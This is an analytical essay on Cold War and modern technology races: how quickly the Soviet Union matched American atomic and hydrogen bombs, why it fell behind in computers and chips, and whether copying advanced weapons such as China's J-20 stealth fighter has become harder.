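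Espionage may have saved the Soviet project less than two years. The project stayed small until Hiroshima, so it could make only limited use of its early knowledge of plutonium. Having the bomb's design early also helped less while there was no plutonium to put in it, and problems at the first production reactor shut it down for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947.

Even if the spies saved the Soviet Union two years, the American monopoly would have lasted only until 1951 without them. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Knowing how to build a bomb was evidently less than half the task, and Stalin was willing to impose hardships that a British government could not.

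### Two dates for the Soviet hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The United States tested one in November 1952 that was as powerful as ten million tons of TNT, or ten megatons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion nine months later, in August 1953, but it yielded about 0.4 megatons, mostly from fission. Nicknamed the "layer cake", it had layers of fusion fuel and fission material, and there was a limit to how powerful its designers could make it.

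In the American device, a fission bomb compressed a separate second stage, which designers could make much larger. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb, of 1.6 megatons, in November 1955. The Soviet lag was therefore nine months for a weapon with some fusion in it, and three years for the design that made explosions of many megatons possible. The three-year lag is the better measure of the gap in destructive power.

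Spying seems to have mattered less for the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept, which the Soviet leaders gave to one team of physicists and withheld from another. Andrei Sakharov, who was on the second team, came up with the "layer cake" design. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists also discovered the two-stage design themselves. In a letter to the party leadership shortly before the 1955 test, they said they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought they had because American explosions were so large.

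American actions did push the Soviets to work faster. In early 1949 Soviet plans for a hydrogen bomb were still tentative, and Beria did not act on a recommendation from his physicists that summer. After President Truman announced the American project at the end of January 1950, Stalin approved a Soviet one within about four weeks. With skilled physicists and evidence that such a bomb was possible, the Soviet Union closed the gap in hydrogen bombs faster than it had closed the gap in atomic bombs, apparently without a stolen design.

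### The missile gap

The United States next feared that it had fallen behind. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The first successful American test came fifteen months later. In 1958 American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. That many might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

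In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, as saying that the United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet Union had won the race to test an ICBM first, but in 1958 it had chosen not to start a race to build more of them.

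Fear of a missile gap helped the United States build a large lead that kept growing after the fear had gone. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists 60 American ICBM warheads at the end of 1961 and 213 a year later. American analysts had expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, and Soviet missiles much sooner than they came. In both cases they had little direct evidence and guessed at what the Soviet Union could do or would want to do.

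### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures are outside estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
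| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 |

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs, and few people knew the number. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) includes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, complained that only a handful of officials knew whether the total was five, fifty or five hundred.

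The bombs were also hard to use. In early 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Each weighed about five tons and took a large crew around two days to put together. A B-29 bomber could carry only one, and until 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29s adapted to carry atomic bombs. These planes needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

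In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep the Soviet army out of western Europe.

Some Americans still wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, or before it had many. Soon after the war General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech suggesting starting a war to force others to keep the peace, and the government disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended the general in charge of its war college for saying he could destroy the Soviet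 bomb sites in a week.

Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950. They doubted that atomic bombing would make the Soviet government give in, and expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Europe and Asia in response. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. While the American stockpile was small, the military argument alone was probably enough to rule out an attack.

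Threats did not work well either. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions, so he made a point of refusing them. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. He did not expect a war soon, because the United States was sending its soldiers home. But his toughness also helped bring about NATO, the Western military alliance.

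The United States became far more able to destroy the Soviet Union after losing its monopoly on atomic bombs. The total explosive power of its stockpile rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to about 17,500 in 1957, as it added hydrogen bombs. Holloway describes a later Russian study, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war with its 1953 fission bombs but could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert by 1957. By then the Soviet Union had hundreds of nuclear weapons.

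### The Baruch Plan

The monopoly might also have ended by agreement. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place, and no country could veto the penalties. The Soviet Union proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up controls.

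Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement then collapsed, only the Americans would have had bombs or experience making them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

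*Are you really in a race?* attributes the failure of early control proposals to a lack of American interest and to Stalin's distrust. The two governments also held no serious talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and the presentation of the control plan. Holloway thinks it would have been better to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, though he came to doubt that this would have persuaded Stalin not to build one. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, and Soviet policy after Hiroshima was to build a bomb as fast as possible.

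### Why a laggard may need only enough

The Soviet Union remained behind in number of weapons after it got the bomb. In 1955 it had about as many weapons as the United States had in 1949, and in 1961 about as many as the United States had in 1955. It was six years behind both times, but the gap grew from about 2,200 weapons to almost 20,000.

This mattered less than it would have in a naval race. Tirpitz had also hoped that a smaller fleet would deter a larger one, but a larger fleet can sink a smaller one or keep it in port. A nuclear warhead can destroy a city without first defeating the enemy's warheads. To deter an attack, a country only needs to be able to do unacceptable damage after its rival has struck first.

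The number of warheads a country can land after a surprise attack is the number it had, times the fraction that survives, times the fraction of survivors that reaches its targets. In 1962 the Soviet Union had about 3,300 warheads and the United States about 27,400. If only 5% of the Soviet warheads had survived and half of those had got through, about 80 would still have landed. These fractions are invented, but the same calculation applies to any others, so the leader's total matters mainly through its effect on the fraction that survives. The country that is behind can offset a bigger attack by hiding its weapons better as well as by building more.

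A few weapons are not always enough. Four ICBMs at one known site, as in 1961, might not have survived an attack. But a much smaller arsenal than the American one can be enough if it is hard to destroy. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that the American and Russian arsenals were 10 to 20 times larger than any other country's, but thought that almost all the smaller nuclear powers could still inflict enormous destruction.

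Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, goes further, arguing that the United States never managed to sustain or exploit its technical superiority. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the obvious counterexample, because Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba when the United States had about eight times as many warheads. American nuclear superiority may have influenced him, but so may the stronger American conventional forces around Cuba. In their letters to each other, he and President Kennedy appealed to their shared understanding that nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

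Soviet leaders decided after the crisis that they had to match the American total anyway. According to Holloway, their reason was political, since they believed the United States would not treat them as equals until they had as many weapons. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had an estimated 40,000 of the world's 70,000 warheads.

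## Why did the Soviet Union never catch up in computers and microchips?

The Soviet Union was falling further behind the United States in computers even as it was catching up in nuclear weapons. It had started building computers only a few years after the United States and had able designers. But its factories struggled to make good computers and chips in large numbers, and American products improved so quickly that Soviet copies were out of date by the time they came out.

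### A good start

Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western ones, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). Factory production began in 1955, at least three years later than in the United States. The CIA thought the logical design of Soviet machines was rather good. The most powerful was the BESM-6, a scientific computer, but its small memory, poor tape drives and unreliable input and output equipment kept it from working at full capacity. The Moscow plant that made it had built only 32 by the end of 1970.

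The Soviet Union had more trouble producing computers in quantity than designing them. From 1955 to 1969 it made about 5,200 digital computers, while the United States made about 90,000. Workers built one model, the Ural-2, mostly by hand, and no two were exactly alike, so a standard program would not run on all of them. Most Soviet computers were for scientists and engineers, because planners in the 1950s gave the industry only enough resources to meet those users' needs. The government did not recognize until the early 1960s that large numbers of computers would be useful for accounts, statistics and other business data.

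### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 the American company IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to build their own version, the Unified System (ES), or Ryad. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), they expected a proven design to save development work and let Soviet users run IBM's large library of programs. Some Soviet specialists thought copying was degrading. Five East European countries joined reluctantly, since they already had national computer programmes.

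Copying IBM's computers was expensive. A senior Soviet scientist put the cost at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, while IBM had spent about $5 billion developing them. East German engineers, who took an IBM computer apart and measured its pieces, needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach working prototypes. Production of the copies began in late 1972, more than two years late. A planning official had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000 machines by 1975, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the Soviet Union and its allies built about 1,700. These had only about a quarter of the memory their designers had intended.

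The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) predicted that copying would widen the gap. It argued that the Soviet bloc had committed itself to following IBM's designs, and that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using the equivalent of Western machines from the early 1970s. This probably overstated the future lag, because by 1984 the first of a new Ryad series was apparently in production, and the CIA suspected that the series copied IBM machines of the late 1970s.

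There was also a reasonable case for copying IBM. Soviet computers had been incompatible with one another, and the factories supplied few programs for them. Ryad gave users a common system and, by the mid-1980s, most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, judges Ryad backward by Western and Japanese standards but still important. However, copying meant that Soviet designers would always have to wait for IBM.

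### Zelenograd

Ryad needed integrated circuits, or chips, which combine many electronic components in one small piece of material. In August 1962 the Soviet government ordered a centre for them at Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow. By early 1971 about 12,800 people worked there.

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Asia Times (2022) and the Computer History Museum's summary of research by the writer Steven Usdin give much of it to Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, two American engineers and spies who had fled to the Soviet bloc in 1950. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* (Malashevich and Malashevich) gives it to Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the electronics industry, but describes how he won over Khrushchev by taking him to see Sarant's laboratory. One of Zelenograd's first directors recalled that equipment from Sarant had saved his institute two or three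 years.

Shokin wanted to copy American chips as well. According to the historian Chris Miller, quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), an engineer named Boris Malin came back from a year in Pennsylvania with one of the first chips sold in the United States. Shokin gave Malin and his colleagues three months to copy it "one-for-one". The Malasheviches explain that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and equipment were different, so engineers had to adapt the American design or make their own. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimates that a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how to reproduce an American microprocessor, the chip that does a small computer's calculations.

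The Malasheviches claim that Zelenograd was never more than three years behind the world's best between 1964 and 1980. They point out that the American company Intel brought out a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1974 and Angstrem, a Zelenograd factory, followed in 1975. By their account, both had 64-kilobit chips in 1979. The CIA thought the Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips and, by the early 1980s, was probably making only samples of the 64-kilobit chip.

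One of the Malasheviches works for Angstrem and may be generous to it. Still, the two accounts are partly compatible, because a laboratory can make a few good chips years before a factory can make millions. The Malasheviches concede that Soviet output was far behind. There was too little money for mass-production plants, so Zelenograd's experimental plants had to make ordinary chips and had less capacity to try out new processes. They write that by about 1980 the centre was falling behind in development too.

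### How far behind?

Estimates of the Soviet lag depend on the product and on what counts as reaching the American level.

| Estimate | Product | Lag | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1971 | First factory-made computers (1955) | At least 3 years | Start of production |
| CIA, 1977 | First Ryad computers (1972) | Nearly 10 years | Start of production of comparable machines |
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers (mid-1970s) | About 7 years | Comparable products |
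| CIA, 1985 | Large general-purpose computers | 7–8 years | First installation |
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4–6 years | First delivery |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years | First delivery |
| Malashevich and Malashevich | Zelenograd chips (1964–80) | 0–3 years | Development of comparable chips |

The lag in large computers grew from about three years in the 1950s to seven or more in the 1970s. It then seems to have held steady, since both the first and the second Ryad series arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they were modeled on. The CIA's estimate of the lag fell from ten years to seven between two reports, but both reports describe much the same machines, so the drop does not show that the Soviet Union was catching up.

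Comparing dates of first delivery also understates the lag of a country that can make only a few machines. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and price would add about four years to the Soviet lag in large computers. In 1972 the Soviet Union made about 1,300 computers, Japan about 3,000 and the United States more than 20,000.

### The moving target

Big Think attributes much of the Soviet difficulty to Moore's law, the pattern in which chipmakers double the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 copied a four-year-old design and could still destroy a city, but a computer design that old was much less useful because rivals were already selling something better.

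If performance doubles every T years and a copy takes L years, the leader's newest product is 2^(L/T) times as good as the copy when the copy arrives. If performance doubles every two years and a copy takes five, the leader's product is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as good. At the same rate of improvement, Ryad's lag of seven to eight years would make the leader's product 11 to 16 times as good.

The copier does even worse if its engineers finish one copy before they start the next. Each copy is 5.7 times behind when it arrives and 32 times behind five years later, just before the next one replaces it. A copy that takes two and a half years instead of five arrives only 2.4 times behind. But copying alone can never close the gap, because engineers cannot start until there is something to copy.

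Janouch's *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science* retells a Moscow joke in which Japanese experts visit to judge how long the Soviet Union will need to catch up. They report that they had thought it was 15 or 20 years behind, but now realise that it is behind for ever.

The arithmetic explains why copying kept the Soviet Union behind, but not why copying took so long or why the copies were poor.

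### Why the factories fell short

Soviet chip factories had low yields (the share of chips that work) in the early 1970s, and the armed forces had first choice of the better chips, which left few for Ryad. Soviet engineers often built a processor from several simple chips where a Western firm would have used one complex chip. The CIA attributed this to weak manufacturing, since a single complex chip is cheaper and more reliable than several simple ones but harder to make.

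Better machinery did not always solve the problem. The Soviet Union bought a complete factory from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires with a thin magnetic coating. The firm handed over the factory in Yerevan in December 1976. Plated-wire memory was already becoming obsolete, and the firm itself stopped making it that same year. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment.

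Low output itself made quality harder to improve. American manufacturers said they learned by doing, because a large production run quickly shows which steps are ruining the chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Central planning discouraged factories from fixing these problems. Managers earned rewards for meeting output targets, so they let faulty computers through and gave customers little support afterwards. Many buyers had to install and repair the machines themselves, and their repairs sometimes changed the circuits so much that standard programs no longer ran. Research institutes designed computers with little thought to how a factory would build them.

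Central planning was a serious handicap, but it did not make a good computer impossible. East Germany also had a planned economy, and its Ryad model, the ES-1040, was well made and apparently very reliable. It could run an unmodified IBM operating system. East German factories used more Western components, and their engineers copied the IBM original more closely.

American computer makers also had far more paying customers. In the Big Think article, Miller calls the vast American civilian market critical to the chip industry. Almost 100,000 of the Digital Equipment Corporation's small PDP-11 computers were in use by the end of 1981. In 1979 a Soviet official hoped that by 1982 the country would be making 1,000 a year of its main series of small computers, which included copies of the PDP-11. Time reported in the 1970s that Soviet shops had no charge accounts to computerise and that the national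 airline still had no computer system for domestic reservations.

Demand for computers in the Soviet Union far exceeded production. But while IBM and Intel could fund new products from sales, a Soviet factory that made a better computer did not earn the money to develop the next one. The government had to pay for each new generation, and chip plants were becoming very expensive. This lack of sales income probably did more lasting damage than any single fault in the factories, because it limited investment and the practice that factories gain from large production runs.

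Secrecy wasted some of the industry's resources. Institutes often did not know what others were doing and repeated their work, and too few experienced programmers had clearance for secret projects. Officials also worried that computers would weaken their control over information. Secrecy seems to have done the most harm where nobody could see the whole effort. The atomic bomb project was extremely secret too, but it succeeded, with one goal and one scientific director, Kurchatov, who had Stalin's full backing. In 1973 the CIA knew of no single authority with the power to coordinate the Ryad computer programme, which had to compete with other computer programmes for chips and factory space.

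### Did Western export controls matter?

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom. In 1971 the CIA reported that CoCom and separate American rules had so far kept the Soviet Union from buying the means to mass-produce chips. Soviet officials had repeatedly tried to buy complete chip plants, which suggests the country could not easily build its own.

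The Malasheviches think the export controls did great harm. A Western chipmaker could buy materials, machines and measuring instruments from specialists in many countries, while the Soviet industry had to make nearly everything itself. Spies brought back only tiny amounts of equipment. Leese (2023) argues in *Cold War Computer Arms Race* that the embargo helped the United States win the Cold War, and recommends a similar strategy against China and Russia today.

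Others can point to how much technology got through the embargo. By 1973 the Soviet Union had reportedly bought two complete French plants for making circuit boards, and it had several dozen precision etching machines, mostly American. Soviet laboratories and factories were making chips with American, British, Japanese and French equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reports the CIA's view that Soviet bloc spies had acquired enough American technology to threaten national security. IBM's published and internal documents had been more useful to Ryad's designers than its computers, and an embargo on machinery could not stop the Soviets from getting the published ones.

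The CoCom export controls kept out chip factories much more effectively than chip designs. Since the Soviet Union was weakest in manufacturing, the controls probably slowed it down, and the success of the East German computer suggests that access to Western parts made a difference. The CIA also expected in 1985 that a complete factory or detailed production know-how would narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. But the Yerevan plant was a complete factory, bought from Japan with full documentation, and it still failed. Without CoCom, the Soviet Union would probably have been fewer years behind, but it would have had the same metals and incentives, and would still have needed to buy another factory a few years later.

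### Precision weapons and Marshal Ogarkov

NATO had fewer troops and tanks in Europe than the Soviet bloc. The United States tried to make up for this with better technology, especially weapons that could find and hit individual targets, an approach that became known as the offset strategy. In a talk at the Hoover Institution (2021), Miller argued that the Soviet Union had kept up in missiles and warheads but not in accuracy, because it could not make chips small and powerful enough to match American missile guidance. President Carter approved several highly accurate weapons in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union had no effective response when they entered service in the 1980s.

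A more accurate warhead can destroy a hardened target with much less explosive power. The distance at which a blast destroys such a target grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power, so halving the distance by which a warhead misses helps about as much as making it eight times more powerful. According to Miller, Soviet officials feared that accurate non-nuclear weapons might even disable their nuclear forces.

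In 1985 the CIA was less sure that computers were holding back Soviet weapons. It thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers in case one failed, and the CIA knew of no test flight that had failed because of its computers. It expected the computer lag to do the most harm in missile defence and in command systems that handled large amounts of data quickly. The Soviet Union still had no supercomputer, nine years after an American company delivered the first commercial one. Spare computers can make up for unreliable parts in a large missile, but they are less practical in small guided weapons, which have little room for them.

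Soviet officers understood the danger early. Adamski, in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, judges that Soviet thinkers were ahead of the West in working out what the new technology meant for war, but the Soviet Union never put their ideas into practice. The best known of these thinkers was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff. FitzGerald (1986), in *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War*, found that Ogarkov consistently predicted a revolution in military affairs in his writings from 1977 to 1985.

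In 1983 Ogarkov told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that numbers of troops and weapons meant little. According to Leese, Ogarkov said the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American arms "for a generation or two" because modern military power depended on computers. Gelb published the conversation only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so hindsight may have influenced his account. In another version, Gelb remembered Ogarkov adding that better technology would require economic and then political reform, which Soviet leaders were unwilling to attempt.

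### Did the gap change Soviet policy?

The lag in computers was only one part of a wider economic decline, and historians disagree about how far that decline explains why Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, made peace with the West. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material pressure mattered much more than scholars had thought. They say that growth worsened sharply in the mid-1970s, but that Soviet leaders did not understand how serious this was until the early 1980s.

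Mark Kramer objected that Soviet leaders were already worrying about relative decline in 1980, and that no leader before Gorbachev would have considered his liberal reforms. If so, economic trouble alone cannot explain the change. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, likewise faults Brooks and Wohlforth for leaving out the reformers whose ideas Gorbachev adopted.

In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg (2014) replies that policy had begun to change before Gorbachev. In December 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his colleagues that Soviet troops would not enter Poland even if the opposition movement Solidarity took control. One of his reasons was that Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet economy. This is good evidence that economic weakness restrained Soviet leaders, but we can infer little from it about chips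 in particular.

The gap in computers probably mattered most by persuading the armed forces to accept reform. A congressional study, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1988, concluded that Soviet defence leaders were going along with Gorbachev because they feared worse trouble if the economy did not change, and it cited Soviet backwardness in computers, lasers and robotics. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* describes how Gorbachev was still urging Soviet scientists and factories in 1987 to narrow the gap with the West, with microelectronics and computers among the industries that were to lead the effort.

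## Why has copying advanced weapons become harder?

Soviet planners copied IBM's computers partly because they expected a proven design to save them work. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this kind of saving the "advantage of backwardness". A country that starts late can use the leaders' discoveries without paying for the research and skip the designs that failed. Many political scientists assumed that the same was true of weapons. Kenneth Waltz, for example, expected rival great powers to end up with very similar weapons.

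*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the advantage of copying other countries' weapons was large before the First World War and has shrunk a great deal since. In 1905 Japan's navy sailed mostly British-built warships, but by 1913 it had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British equivalents. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan, by then a leader in high technology, developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16, but the F-2 was no better and cost at least twice as much to produce.

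### More parts, more ways to fail

A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

The more parts an aircraft has, the more reliable each part generally has to be. Suppose that every part must work and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. An aircraft with n parts then works with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^n. For 300 parts this is about 97%, but for 300,000 parts it is less than one in ten trillion. To get back to 97%, the manufacturer would have to cut the fault rate to 1 in 10 million. Real aircraft have backups, and many of their parts are not vital, so they can tolerate a higher fault rate than this.

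The parts also have to work together. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n parts, so an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but some interact in ways that are hard to foresee. In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli gives the example of a perfect component that corrodes because of the metal next to it. The Gillis say such problems grow exponentially. Counting pairs suggests they grow more slowly, with the square of the number of parts, but that is still a millionfold increase for a thousandfold increase in parts.

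Modern weapons also leave less room for error. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating make it hard for radar to detect, but three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect.

A country copying an advanced weapon needs laboratories, machines and skilled workers nearly as good as the leader's, which Andrea and Mauro Gilli call absorptive capacity. Ordinary industry once supplied most of this capacity. Carmakers could use the same machine tools as makers of sewing machines, and Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to make aircraft engines. Military engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial company has. During the Cold War, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

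### What blueprints leave out

More of the know-how behind weapons is now tacit. An engineer with thirty years in a factory may see at once that one design will be easier to make than another, without being able to explain why. Developing a weapon involves a huge number of such judgements, along with years of tinkering that nobody fully records. A stolen drawing shows what the designers chose but often not why, so a copier may not know which details are safe to change.

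Advanced weapons also now require more knowledge than one person can have. Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from a project as large as the F-35 could pass on only a small part of the knowledge behind it.

Even the country that invented something can lose the ability to make it. In the 1990s and in 2005, the United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

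### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters

The Gillis tested their argument by comparing two rising powers. Germany was badly placed to copy HMS *Dreadnought*. It had little more than ten years' experience of building modern warships, and its navy ignored early intelligence about the new design. Tirpitz had also obstructed research on turbines, the engines that gave the British ship its speed. Germany nevertheless matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. By 1911 German companies were making turbines as good as British ones, and at the Battle of Jutland the two fleets shot about equally well, with about 2.5% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hitting their targets. However, Germany could not afford to build enough of these ships.

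China had much more help. The American F-22 fighter, which entered service in 2005, combined stealth with engines that let it fly efficiently at supersonic speeds and software that merges data from many sensors. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters. China also recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies, bought foreign engines and radars, and obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia.

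China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. The Gillis judged it clearly inferior to the F-22. Radar could detect it more easily from the sides and rear, its flight-control software had problems, and it flew with older, weaker engines. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but one of the engines meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. China had also struggled to copy an older Russian fighter, the Su-27. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the original.

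Copying did not make the J-20 very cheap either. The Gillis cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20%, but these estimates give a saving of 16 to 30%.

Their last piece of evidence is that the United States would have had trouble copying its own aircraft. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a 2017 study found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for the whole fleet. Some of that money would presumably have gone on factory equipment and new contracts with suppliers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much know-how had been lost.

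### Was the comparison fair?

The security scholar Robert Farley thought the argument had large implications. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (The Diplomat, 2019), he noted that many theories assume military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers. But in a second column for The Diplomat, he objected that the *Dreadnought* had mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. He suggested that precision-guided weapons, which China seemed to have mastered, were a better modern parallel.

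In the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the Gillis replied that the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and relied on turbines and aiming instruments that were still new. They added that the F-22 could equally count as a rearrangement of existing technology, since the F-117 already looked as small as a golf ball on radar and the F-22 reduced this to a marble. This answer partly concedes Farley's point. Germany could make or buy the main parts of a dreadnought, but in 2005 only the United States had the parts of an F-22.

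Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. In the second part of their reply, the Gillis answered that being second may be of little use when stealth competes with detection, because a small defect can make an aircraft visible and radars keep improving. That argument is strong for a fight between a J-20 and an F-22, but weaker for China's many possible opponents that have no F-22s.

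The Gillis' comparison of Germany's three to five years with China's twenty is also weak because the twenty years run from the start of the Chinese project. The J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22. The F-22 had taken about twenty years to develop, so China needed about as long as the United States had, though for a worse aircraft. Complexity has slowed the leader as well as the copier, and a long lag does less harm when the leader takes decades to produce a replacement. A Soviet computer that arrived seven years late competed with much newer American machines, but in 2017 the F-22 was still the best American fighter for air combat.

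Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom the Gillis had criticised, had written that copying particular technologies was not difficult, and that military technology might become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019), in the same journal. The Gillis' general answer to this argument is that commercial parts still have to work together inside a weapon, and that commercial firms have little experience of making them do so.

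According to Mauro Gilli, the most common objection was that a state with enough political will can find a way to copy advanced weapons. He replied that will and money were enough in the first half of the twentieth century, but that some manufacturing skills now take decades of practice, however badly a government wants them. The Soviet atomic bomb fits his account of the earlier period, and his main example of the newer difficulty was Chinese jet engines.

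### China since 2019

China now appears to have the engine it lacked. Trud's *Китай направи пробив*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, says that the first production J-20 with two WS-15 engines flew on 27 December 2025. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* (2026) puts the engine's maximum thrust at 180–185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F-22's engine and 191 for the F-35's. Both reports rely on images from outside the programme, and thrust does not show how many hours the engine can run between overhauls.

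The WS-15 engine's history supports the Gillis' account of why copying is slow. China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s. According to Trud, one of the last obstacles was making turbine blades and disks of good enough quality in large numbers, which takes manufacturing experience that a blueprint does not provide. The engine reached production aircraft about twenty years after its American counterpart. But the Gillis had also quoted experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow the engine gap soon, and within seven years China had narrowed it considerably.

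Production has grown even faster. The table gives estimates from *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, by the British defence institute RUSI. The J-16 is a non-stealthy fighter that China developed from the Su-27 family.

| Aircraft | In service, 2020 | In service, 2025 | Built per year, 2020 | Built per year, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-20 | about 50 | about 300 | about 20 | about 120 |
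| J-16 | 90–100 | about 450 | about 40 | about 100 |

RUSI describes the 2020 version of the J-20 as relatively immature and the current one as technologically mature. It expects about 1,000 to be in service by 2030. China also makes fighters equipped to jam enemy radars. In the West, only the United States and Australia operate such aircraft. These fighters require the kind of integration that the Gillis thought would hold China back.

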